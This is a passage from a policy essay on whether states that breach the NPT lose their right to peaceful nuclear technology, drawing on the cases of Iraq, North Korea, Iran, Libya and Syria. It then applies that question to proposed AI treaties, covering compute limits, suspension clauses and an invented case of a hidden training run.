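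Some of the losses were permanent. Inspectors removed Iraq's highly enriched uranium and destroyed equipment and buildings belonging to the weapons programme. Iraq had no claim to these if Article II prohibited the work they were used for. But destroying a centrifuge does not prevent a state from lawfully building another once the order against it has ended.

On 15 December 2010, the Security Council adopted resolution 1957, which "terminated" its earlier limits on Iraq. By then Iraq had signed an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and was applying it provisionally. The Council did not grant Iraq a new right or ask the NPT's other parties to readmit it to the benefits of Article IV. Iraq had been a party throughout, and once the limits ended, it was in the same legal position as any other non-nuclear-weapon state.

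However, the nineteen years also show how long a conditional order can last. For an Iraqi engineer who started work in 1991, a suspended right would have differed little in practice from a lost one. By the late 1990s the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still make weapons material, but the limits remained for more than a decade after that, including over seven years after the American-led invasion of 2003 removed the government that had broken the rules. Lifting them required a new Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members could have vetoed.

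### What an order to stop proves

Goodman observes that the sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran rest on the UN Charter, and that both the UN and the IAEA are older than the NPT. The Charter lets the Security Council act when it identifies a threat to international peace, even if the state concerned has broken no treaty. The Council can tell a government to stop doing something that was previously lawful. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty.

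In 1992, the UN Security Council ordered Libya to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that an aviation treaty allowed it to try them itself, and it asked the International Court of Justice for interim protection against pressure to surrender them. The court refused because the Council's order appeared to prevail over the treaty, whatever Libya's rights had been before. It did not hold that Libya had forfeited those rights by misbehaving. This was only an interim decision, but the same reasoning would apply to a state that invokes Article IV against an order to stop enriching uranium.

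So a Security Council order to stop nuclear work does not show whether the state had already lost its right. Even if a violation ended the right automatically, the Council might still want to issue an order, because it can back an order with sanctions. The scope of an order and the way it ends are better evidence, and in Iraq's case both suggest that the right was suspended rather than lost.

Iran's case has followed the same course, but the settlement did not last. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and reprocessing, and it began imposing sanctions that December. Under the July 2015 agreement, Iran could enrich uranium but accepted limits on the amount and level in exchange for an end to the Council's earlier measures. The agreement provides that carrying it out will enable Iran to "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". That wording implies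 that Iran already had the right but could not yet make full use of it. The UN sanctions returned in September 2025, along with the demand to suspend enrichment. The Arms Control Association considers further action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China can veto it.

### North Korea's claim

North Korea has gone furthest in breaking the rules, yet other governments have avoided telling it that it has no right to peaceful nuclear energy. The Board found it in non-compliance in April 1993, the month after it first announced that it would leave the NPT. Ford recounts that North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, just before the withdrawal took effect. In October 1994 the United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors to be built there. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactors and reprocessing plant that could supply a weapons programme, and to comply fully with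 its safeguards agreement before key nuclear parts of the new reactors arrived.

North Korea had therefore obtained a promise of more nuclear power than it had before, while it was still in violation. The Americans offered the reactors to get a freeze, not to fulfil a duty under Article IV, so the offer doesn't prove that they thought North Korea was entitled to them. But the agreement reflects a recurring preference in these cases. Governments try to take enrichment and reprocessing away from a violator, but are often willing to let it have reactors that run on imported fuel.

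The 1994 agreement collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea in 2002 with evidence of secret enrichment. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was completing its withdrawal from the NPT. The treaty's other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal took effect. Ford describes how the chairs of NPT conferences kept the country's name plate behind their desk, because displaying it or throwing it away would have implied a position on whether North Korea was still a party.

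On 19 September 2005, North Korea signed a joint statement with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The North promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes and to return to the NPT at an early date. It also "stated that it has the right to peaceful uses of nuclear energy". The other five "expressed their respect" and agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time".

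North Korea's case is a strong precedent for Iran's supporters. The United States and four other governments agreed to a text that expressed respect for North Korea's claim to the right, even though it had broken its safeguards agreement, declared itself outside the treaty and announced seven months earlier that it had nuclear weapons. No state had given stronger grounds for saying it had forfeited the right. The text also fits the idea that the right belongs to every sovereign state, since North Korea did not consider itself a party to the NPT at the time.

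But the negotiators chose "respect", a word that falls well short of agreement and committed nobody. The same day, the American delegation said that North Korea's claim to the right should depend on verified elimination of its nuclear weapons and programmes and on full compliance with the NPT and IAEA safeguards. It said the "appropriate time" to discuss a reactor would come only after North Korea had met these conditions. The Americans were thus describing a right that North Korea could use only after it disarmed. This resembles the conditional reading, although it allows a violator to regain the use of the right.

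North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Ford writes that China had until then kept the Security Council from acting on North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. Five days after the test, the Council adopted resolution 1718, which ordered North Korea to abandon all nuclear weapons and "existing nuclear programmes" completely, verifiably and irreversibly. Unlike the order to Iraq, this one made no exception for medical isotopes and set no condition under which the programmes could resume. The word "irreversible" also sounds more like forfeiture than anything the Council wrote about Iraq or Iran.

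Even so, the Council did not rule out a future peaceful programme. The order covered existing programmes, many of which were for weapons. In the same resolution, the Council demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and called on it to work towards carrying out the 2005 joint statement, which foresaw talks about a reactor. If North Korea returned as a non-nuclear-weapon state, Article IV would apply to it as it does to "all the Parties". The order is still in force, but North Korea has ignored it. It added an enrichment plant, which it showed to visiting American scientists in 2010.

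Ford mentions that in 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all states to stop nuclear cooperation with any country that withdraws from the treaty, and to make that country give up or return nuclear items it acquired while it was a party. Governments did not adopt this as a general rule. The closest they came was the non-binding advice to suppliers in resolution 1887.

### Libya and Syria

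The Security Council never ordered Libya or Syria to halt its nuclear work. Both states settled their cases with the IAEA, and those cases show more clearly than Iraq's what a government must do to restore its standing.

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programme, after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Handl calls the renunciation voluntary. In the following months American and British teams shipped out centrifuge parts, uranium compounds and documents that included a bomb design. Russia took back highly enriched fuel it had supplied for Libya's research reactor at Tajoura. In March 2004, when most of this was under way, the Board found Libya in non-compliance and praised its cooperation in the same resolution.

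Libya lost its whole enrichment programme but kept its research reactor, which switched to low-enriched fuel in 2006. France signed a memorandum on nuclear cooperation with Libya in July 2007, including a possible reactor to desalinate seawater, and Russia signed a cooperation agreement the next year. In September 2008, less than five years after Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programme, the IAEA reported that inspections there would be routine from then on. Muammar Gaddafi, who had authorised the weapons programme, was still in power.

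Nobody built a power reactor in Libya, and in 2011 rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that persuading Libya to disarm had been a trick to leave it open to attack. This history affects whether other violators will want to follow Libya's example, though it has no bearing on Libya's legal rights. A government that expects to be attacked may value a secret programme more than French or Russian reactors.

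The Board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011, over the reactor that Israel had bombed, and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China had voted against the finding, and the Council took no action. Syria therefore faced no UN order to halt nuclear work, and it kept a small research reactor near Damascus. The suppliers' new rule did make Syria ineligible to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology, although probably no one would have sold it any.

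The deadlock ended only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. On 17 July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about nuclear material at a site Syria had never declared, according to SANA's *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (2026). Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. About 55 tonnes were in 8,808 fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, as Dünya's *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* reports. Syria also opened the bombed site at Deir ez-Zor, where experts began digging the reactor's remains out from under reinforced concrete, and it handed over design information and inventories the Board had requested in 2011.

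On 1 September the IAEA reported that it could now establish what the Assad government had failed to declare, including the reactor (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*). The agency wrote that it had been able to "clarify and resolve" its outstanding questions (quoted in Al-Monitor, 2026). Syria thus closed its case by proving the accusation against it, although its former government had always claimed that the building was an ordinary military site.

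On 9 September the Board adopted a resolution to "terminate" the provisions of its 2011 decision on Syria. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026) reported that Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia proposed the resolution and no member objected. The Board took Syria off its agenda and returned it to the routine inspections used for other non-nuclear-weapon states. According to Dünya, the resolution stresses that the Board should be able to establish the end of a violation as clearly as the violation itself. On the same day, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

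The Board also noted that Syria "remains bound" by the NPT and asked it to continue the excavation. Syria did not have to send the uranium abroad. Its foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said the material would stay in the country under safeguards. This is more lenient than Ford's 2005 demand that a violator destroy or return items connected with a serious breach. But Syria had not enriched the uranium, and its reactor was in ruins. The uranium would be of little use for a weapon unless Syria built new plants, which inspectors would now have a better chance of finding.

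Al-Shaibani said the decision had restored Syria's standing among the parties to the NPT. His phrase suggests that Syria had lost something, but standing is closer to reputation than to a right, and Syria had remained a party throughout. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Dünya mentions the Board saying that Syria had lost its right to peaceful technology or was getting it back. Syria and the IAEA had already signed a memorandum on peaceful uses on 29 July, six weeks before the Board's decision. It would be odd for the IAEA to plan nuclear projects with Syria at that point if the finding had taken away Syria's right to them.

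Within a week of the decision, Syria and the IAEA signed a cooperation plan for 2026 to 2031 covering health, farming, water, industry, safety and energy planning, according to Anews' *Syria says cooperation with UN agency supports transfer of peaceful nuclear technology* (2026). The head of Syria's atomic energy commission said the earlier memorandum would help turn the end of Syria's non-compliance into development projects. In *Syria*, a British statement to the Board, Farrey (2026) described the decision as a chance to show the value of cooperating with the IAEA. Governments thus treated help with peaceful technology partly as a reward for compliance, which fits Ford's view of cooperation better than Iran's.

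### The six cases side by side

The table adds Romania, which faced no measures after the Board's finding.

| State | Who acted, and on what authority | What the state lost | What it kept or gained | What ended the measures | What others said about the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Security Council, under the UN Charter | Nearly all nuclear work, and material usable in weapons | Isotopes for medicine, farming and industry | A Council resolution in 2010 | The Council found an NPT violation but did not declare the right lost |
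| Romania | IAEA Board, under the Statute | Nothing by order | Its civil programme | No measures to end | No declaration of loss |
| North Korea | IAEA Board in 1994, Security Council from 2006 | IAEA help, then all existing programmes, by an order it ignores | An offer of two reactors in 1994 | Still in force | Five governments "expressed their respect" for its claim in 2005 |
| Libya | Libya itself, by agreement with Britain and the United States | Its enrichment programme | A research reactor and offers of cooperation | Routine inspections from 2008 | No declaration of loss |
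| Iran | Security Council, under the UN Charter | Permission to enrich, and some IAEA help | A power reactor, and medical and farming projects | The 2015 agreement, until sanctions returned in 2025 | The 2015 agreement refers to "its right" |
| Syria | IAEA Board, under the Statute | Good standing, and eligibility for sensitive technology | A research reactor, and its uranium under safeguards | A Board resolution in 2026 | No declaration of loss |

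Neither the IAEA Board nor the Security Council declared in any of the six cases that the state had lost its right to peaceful nuclear technology. When they imposed restrictions, they withheld help or ordered the state to stop certain work, and they usually exempted medicine and farming. Iraq and Syria regained their position when the body that had acted against them ended its measures, and neither had to ask the NPT's parties to restore a right. This is what one would expect if a violation limits a state's use of the right without ending the right itself.

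A supporter of the conditional reading could answer that the right lapses when a state breaks the rules and revives when it complies, without anyone declaring it. The cases don't rule this out. But such a lapse would cover all of a violator's nuclear work, and nobody treated Syria's research reactor as illegitimate during the country's fifteen years of non-compliance, or Bushehr during Iran's. The silence of the Board and the Council on Article IV is weaker evidence, because they already had the powers they needed under the Statute and the Charter, and a ruling would have started an argument they could avoid.

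The cases also count against the view that a violator keeps all its rights. Iran invoked its inalienable right when the Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment, but the Council imposed sanctions anyway, with the votes of several Non-Aligned members. No state in the table stopped a measure by appealing to Article IV. Those that got measures lifted did so by opening sites, accounting for material or, in Iran's case, accepting limits on its nuclear programme. Sokolski, who wants tougher enforcement, complained in 2010 that Washington and its allies had still not seriously penalised Iran or North Korea. By then the Council had imposed several rounds of sanctions on both, but neither had changed course.

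A change of government seems to have helped more than any sanction. Romania, Iraq and Syria all closed their cases under new leaders, who could blame the violations on their predecessors. Libya's was the only government to admit to its own secret work and complete the process. Regaining what was lost is therefore harder in practice than the Board's resolution on Syria suggests, because the leaders of Iran and North Korea would have to expose their own conduct and then trust other states to keep their side of the arrangement.

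## Whether breaching limits on AI could cost a state its right to develop AI

The NPT's drafters left open what a state loses if it joins the treaty and then cheats, and governments that want to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty will face the same question. As of late November 2026, no binding treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state may develop, and none recognises a right to develop AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals to govern the computing power behind AI as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

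The accord that President Trump and six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and no other state is a party to it. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI the same month. They plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models and warn each other of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. The two leaders also agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes Trump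 telling Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Some governments already speak of AI as a right. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has said that his nation has a legitimate right to prioritise AI and nuclear technology, according to Mehr News.

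### What the proposals would take away

Several proposals for an AI treaty borrow from the NPT. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew some of its principles from it, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Klein and Patrick of the NPT as a model for AI, and summarises the NPT's bargain as access to peaceful technology "conditioned on compliance with IAEA safeguards". The summary gives the conditional reading without noting that it is disputed. Article IV doesn't mention safeguards, so if drafters copied its wording in the belief that it contains this condition, their treaty would be open to the same dispute.

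*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and penalises violations, and technical means of checking compliance. The paper covers only the technical means. The rules and the institution determine what a violator loses, and few proposals spell these out as treaty clauses.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft, with fifteen articles and commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards "superintelligence", meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations, or operations, on specialised chips, and the draft limits that number. It bans training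 runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires inspectors to approve those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover work that was fairly ordinary when the draft appeared.

Checking whether a state has broken these limits is mostly a matter of counting, whereas applying Article II of the NPT requires judging what a programme is for. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the AI draft requires the parties to assume that it has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and the clause gives the state no opportunity to show otherwise. This goes further than Goodman, who argued only that a state which hides nuclear work loses the presumption that its purpose is peaceful. Inspectors therefore do not have to argue about intentions, but the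 clause treats a company that exceeds the limits by miscounting its operations like one that is trying to build a superintelligence.

Unlike the NPT, the draft specifies who judges violations. A party that suspects another must notify it, and the accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, the accuser can go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues model the Council on what they call the NPT's Board of Governors, but that Board belongs to the IAEA and can decide by majority. The Council needs consensus for all its "proactive" decisions. If that includes finding a violation, the Council could not find against the United States or China without that country's consent.

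Once the Council has found a violation, it may require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes. The draft doesn't match these penalties to particular violations. It also sets no time limit on them and provides no procedure for a state to get its hardware back.

Other clauses of the draft are less severe. A state that discovers an illegal training run on its own territory must report and halt it, but the run may resume if the agreement's technical body approves. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance that certain chips are not doing banned work, the chips' owner must switch them off, presumably until inspectors find a way to check them. A similar finding by the IAEA Board doesn't require anything to be shut down. The chip clause is closer to a precaution than a punishment, since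 it applies even if nobody has done anything wrong.

The draft's most drastic rules cover Protective Actions. As a last resort, a party with "credible evidence" that another state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the draft's limits may sabotage, seize or bomb that state's AI hardware. The attacker doesn't have to wait for the Council, which reviews the action afterwards. The attack must end when the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, when the state has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. The draft is less specific about how a hardware penalty ends.

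Scher and colleagues justify such strikes as self-defence. The strikes face the same objection as the American strikes on Iran, that no armed attack has occurred, and an AI treaty could not override the UN Charter on this point. Parties might consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, although lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go. The draft also permits strikes on states that never joined and so will not have consented.

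Scher and colleagues mention losing a right to AI only when they discuss withdrawal from their draft treaty. They explain in their notes that a state that leaves will "forgo the right to AI infrastructure". It must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The NPT requires only three months' notice and does not oblige a departing state to return anything. The draft's first article also allows only members to own chips that could lead to superintelligence. The treaty would thus turn something that every state is now free to do into a benefit of membership. A state that refused to join could answer, as Iran does about nuclear energy, that its right did not come from the treaty and so the treaty cannot remove it.

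In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that member states regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and deny dangerous systems to outsiders. Membership itself would be the main benefit. The shared benefits might include subsidised access to AI models, computing capacity or cash. A state would be in breach if its domestic rules or enforcement fell short of common standards. Other members and experts from an international organisation would check for breaches, and powerful states would use their own intelligence. Noncompliant states would risk expulsion, which would cut them off from advanced AI hardware and software. O'Keefe's account of enforcement doesn't specify who would vote on expulsion, how long it would last or how a state could return.

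Expulsion has the same drawback as terminating the NPT towards a violator, because it would also release the state from its duties. O'Keefe's plan depends on the United States and its allies controlling the supply of chips. When he wrote, one Taiwanese company made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company made all the machines that print their finest features. An expelled state without access to either company would have had trouble training an advanced model, whatever its legal duties. But China is trying to build its own semiconductor industry, as O'Keefe notes. Expulsion would do much less to restrain a state that had one.

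*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify that a country's oversight of AI meets agreed standards. Other states could ban imports of goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised hardware. A state that lost its certification would mainly lose trade, and the natural way to regain it would be to earn certification again. The plan is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries that fall short, and removes them once they have made the reforms it asked for.

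*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes penalties that increase in steps. A country that stayed out of compliance would have its certification suspended, which would limit its connections to computing systems covered by the arrangement. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international enforcement body, much as the IAEA Board reports states to the Security Council. Participating states might then respond with export controls, and the violator might lose access to shared computing power, which comes closest to matching the penalty to the violation.

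### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

Governments could usually restrict a violator's nuclear work without affecting hospitals. AI is harder to restrict selectively, since the chips that run a hospital's diagnostic software could also help to train a banned model. But Scher and colleagues point out that, with the methods of 2025, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between chips so that a violator could still use AI but not train new systems on a large scale. Similarly, Iran kept its power reactor at Bushehr while under a Security Council order to stop enriching uranium.

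This separation may not last, because an AI system that can do AI research might help create a more dangerous one simply by running. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to help much with this, but they expected monitoring to become harder as models improved. If running a model becomes as dangerous as training one, a penalty that leaves existing services in place will protect other states less.

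A violator can also keep what it gained by cheating. Libya shipped out its centrifuge parts, and Syria let inspectors weigh its uranium, but a state that handed over a trained AI model could have kept a copy. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has the file can copy endlessly for free, as an article in Lawfare observes. O'Keefe raises this problem for benefit-sharing, where a state might accept weights and computing power, then break the agreement and keep them. Nuclear inspectors have a milder version of the problem. Iraq's scientists still knew how to enrich uranium after inspectors had destroyed their equipment, but they would have had to rebuild it, whereas a copied model is ready to use on suitable chips. It would therefore be sensible to restore a violator's lost benefits mainly on the basis of its chips, which inspectors can count, and much less on a promise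 that it has deleted every copy of a model.

The violator may also be a company. Governments ran the secret nuclear programmes in Iraq, Libya and Syria, but private firms train many of the most advanced AI models. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must prevent illegal training anywhere in its jurisdiction, so one firm's secret training run would put the whole country in breach. A national penalty would then harm hospitals and rival firms that had done nothing wrong. States would accept such a penalty more readily if the treaty distinguished a government that reports a violation by one of its companies from a government that hides it. The IAEA Board informally made a similar distinction when it declined to find South Korea in non-compliance over its scientists' undeclared work.

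Losing all access to AI would also do far more damage than losing nuclear energy. Most countries have no nuclear power stations, and those that do can replace the electricity at some cost. O'Keefe notes that AI has many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and they want to refine it to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. A state that forfeited its right to AI under the present wording might have to switch off much of its banking and medicine. Governments would hesitate to impose such a penalty, so threatening it might deter less than threatening a smaller one they were willing to impose. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose could become equally broad, because a rule about goods made with AI would eventually cover most trade if most factories used AI.

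Some lessons from the NPT still apply. If the parties to an AI treaty want a violator to stop training models, they have to write that duty into the treaty, because suspending the treaty would not create it. They also have to specify what a state loses for each kind of violation, so that nobody has to infer a missing condition. The treaty should also say who decides whether a state has violated it. If the accused state is part of the deciding body, it can block a decision, although drafters could require it to abstain.

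The rules for restoring a state's rights need the same care. To avoid a wait like Iraq's nineteen years, an AI treaty could have restrictions expire on a fixed date unless the judge votes to renew them. The restrictions would then end if the judge failed to act, which may be too generous to a government that is still hiding something.

Scher and colleagues would have reason to doubt that penalties that increase in steps are enough. They believe that one successful attempt to build superintelligence could kill everyone, so a first warning might come too late. A government that knows the penalties in advance could also decide that an illegal model is worth a year of restrictions. The first concern is a good reason to let inspectors switch chips off immediately, but not to make the loss of rights permanent, because the danger has passed once the chips are off and inspectors can see everything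 that matters. The second concern is harder to answer, since the violator may keep a copy of the model, and the penalty would have to outweigh the model's value.

### An illustration: one hidden training run

Suppose that Marovia, the invented state with the secret enrichment laboratory, has also joined a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A Marovian company secretly trains a model with three times that many operations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take about five weeks on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips but are unsure about one with 1,000. Marovia's government learns of the run and leaves it out of its reports to protect the company. An employee tells inspectors eight months later, and the company claims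 it only wanted a better tool for designing medicines.

The table compares two invented versions of the treaty. The first copies Article IV of the NPT. It protects an "inalienable right" to develop AI for peaceful purposes "in conformity with" a ban on superintelligence. The computing limit is in a separate article, which this clause doesn't mention. The second version has a clause that suspends particular activities in steps.

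| Question | Treaty worded like Article IV | Treaty with a suspension clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that Marovia broke the treaty? | Each government for itself | A council, by majority, with Marovia abstaining |
| What must stop at once? | Only the illegal training, which is already over | All work at the site, for 30 days, while inspectors examine it |
| What does Marovia lose after a finding? | Whatever each supplier decides to withhold | For one year, new AI chips and permission for runs above 10²² operations |
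| What continues? | Everything Marovia can do with its own chips | Existing AI services and small training runs |
| What happens after a second hidden run? | The same argument again | Inspectors take custody of Marovia's large chip clusters |
| How does Marovia recover? | No procedure, because nobody has formally taken anything away | By declaring all large clusters, handing over the run's records and letting inspectors interview staff, or when the year ends without a vote to renew |

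Under the first treaty, Marovia would admit that it broke the computing limit but deny that this affects its right. It would argue that the right depends only on obeying the ban on superintelligence, and that the company was designing medicines. Its critics would reply that nobody hides a run that size for innocent reasons, and that a state which evades inspection cannot prove that it respects the ban. Both arguments resemble ones made in the dispute over Iran. Only some suppliers would stop selling chips to Marovia. The company could keep using the model because no clause requires it to stop.

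Under the second treaty, the governments would have less to argue about. The council would need to establish that the run exceeded the limit and that Marovia concealed it, but not what the company intended. Marovia would lose permission for specific activities for a set time, but would keep the AI services its hospitals and banks already use. The treaty could include an "inalienable right" to AI without contradiction, as long as it also explicitly allowed the council to suspend those activities.

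The suspension clause would still be hard to apply and enforce. The council could order the company to delete the model, but inspectors could not prove that no copy survived. They could only watch Marovia's large clusters for signs that someone was using it. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to measure how much computing a run had used, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that meters built into the chips are not yet good enough. Marovia might have enough allies on the council to block a finding, or it might withdraw from the treaty when the suspension began. The draft by Scher and colleagues guards against withdrawal by making departing states give up their large chip clusters first. The ban on buying chips would have little effect on a state that makes its own. If the United States or China had hidden the run, the other members could vote to suspend its permission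 to train large models, but they would have few ways to enforce the decision.
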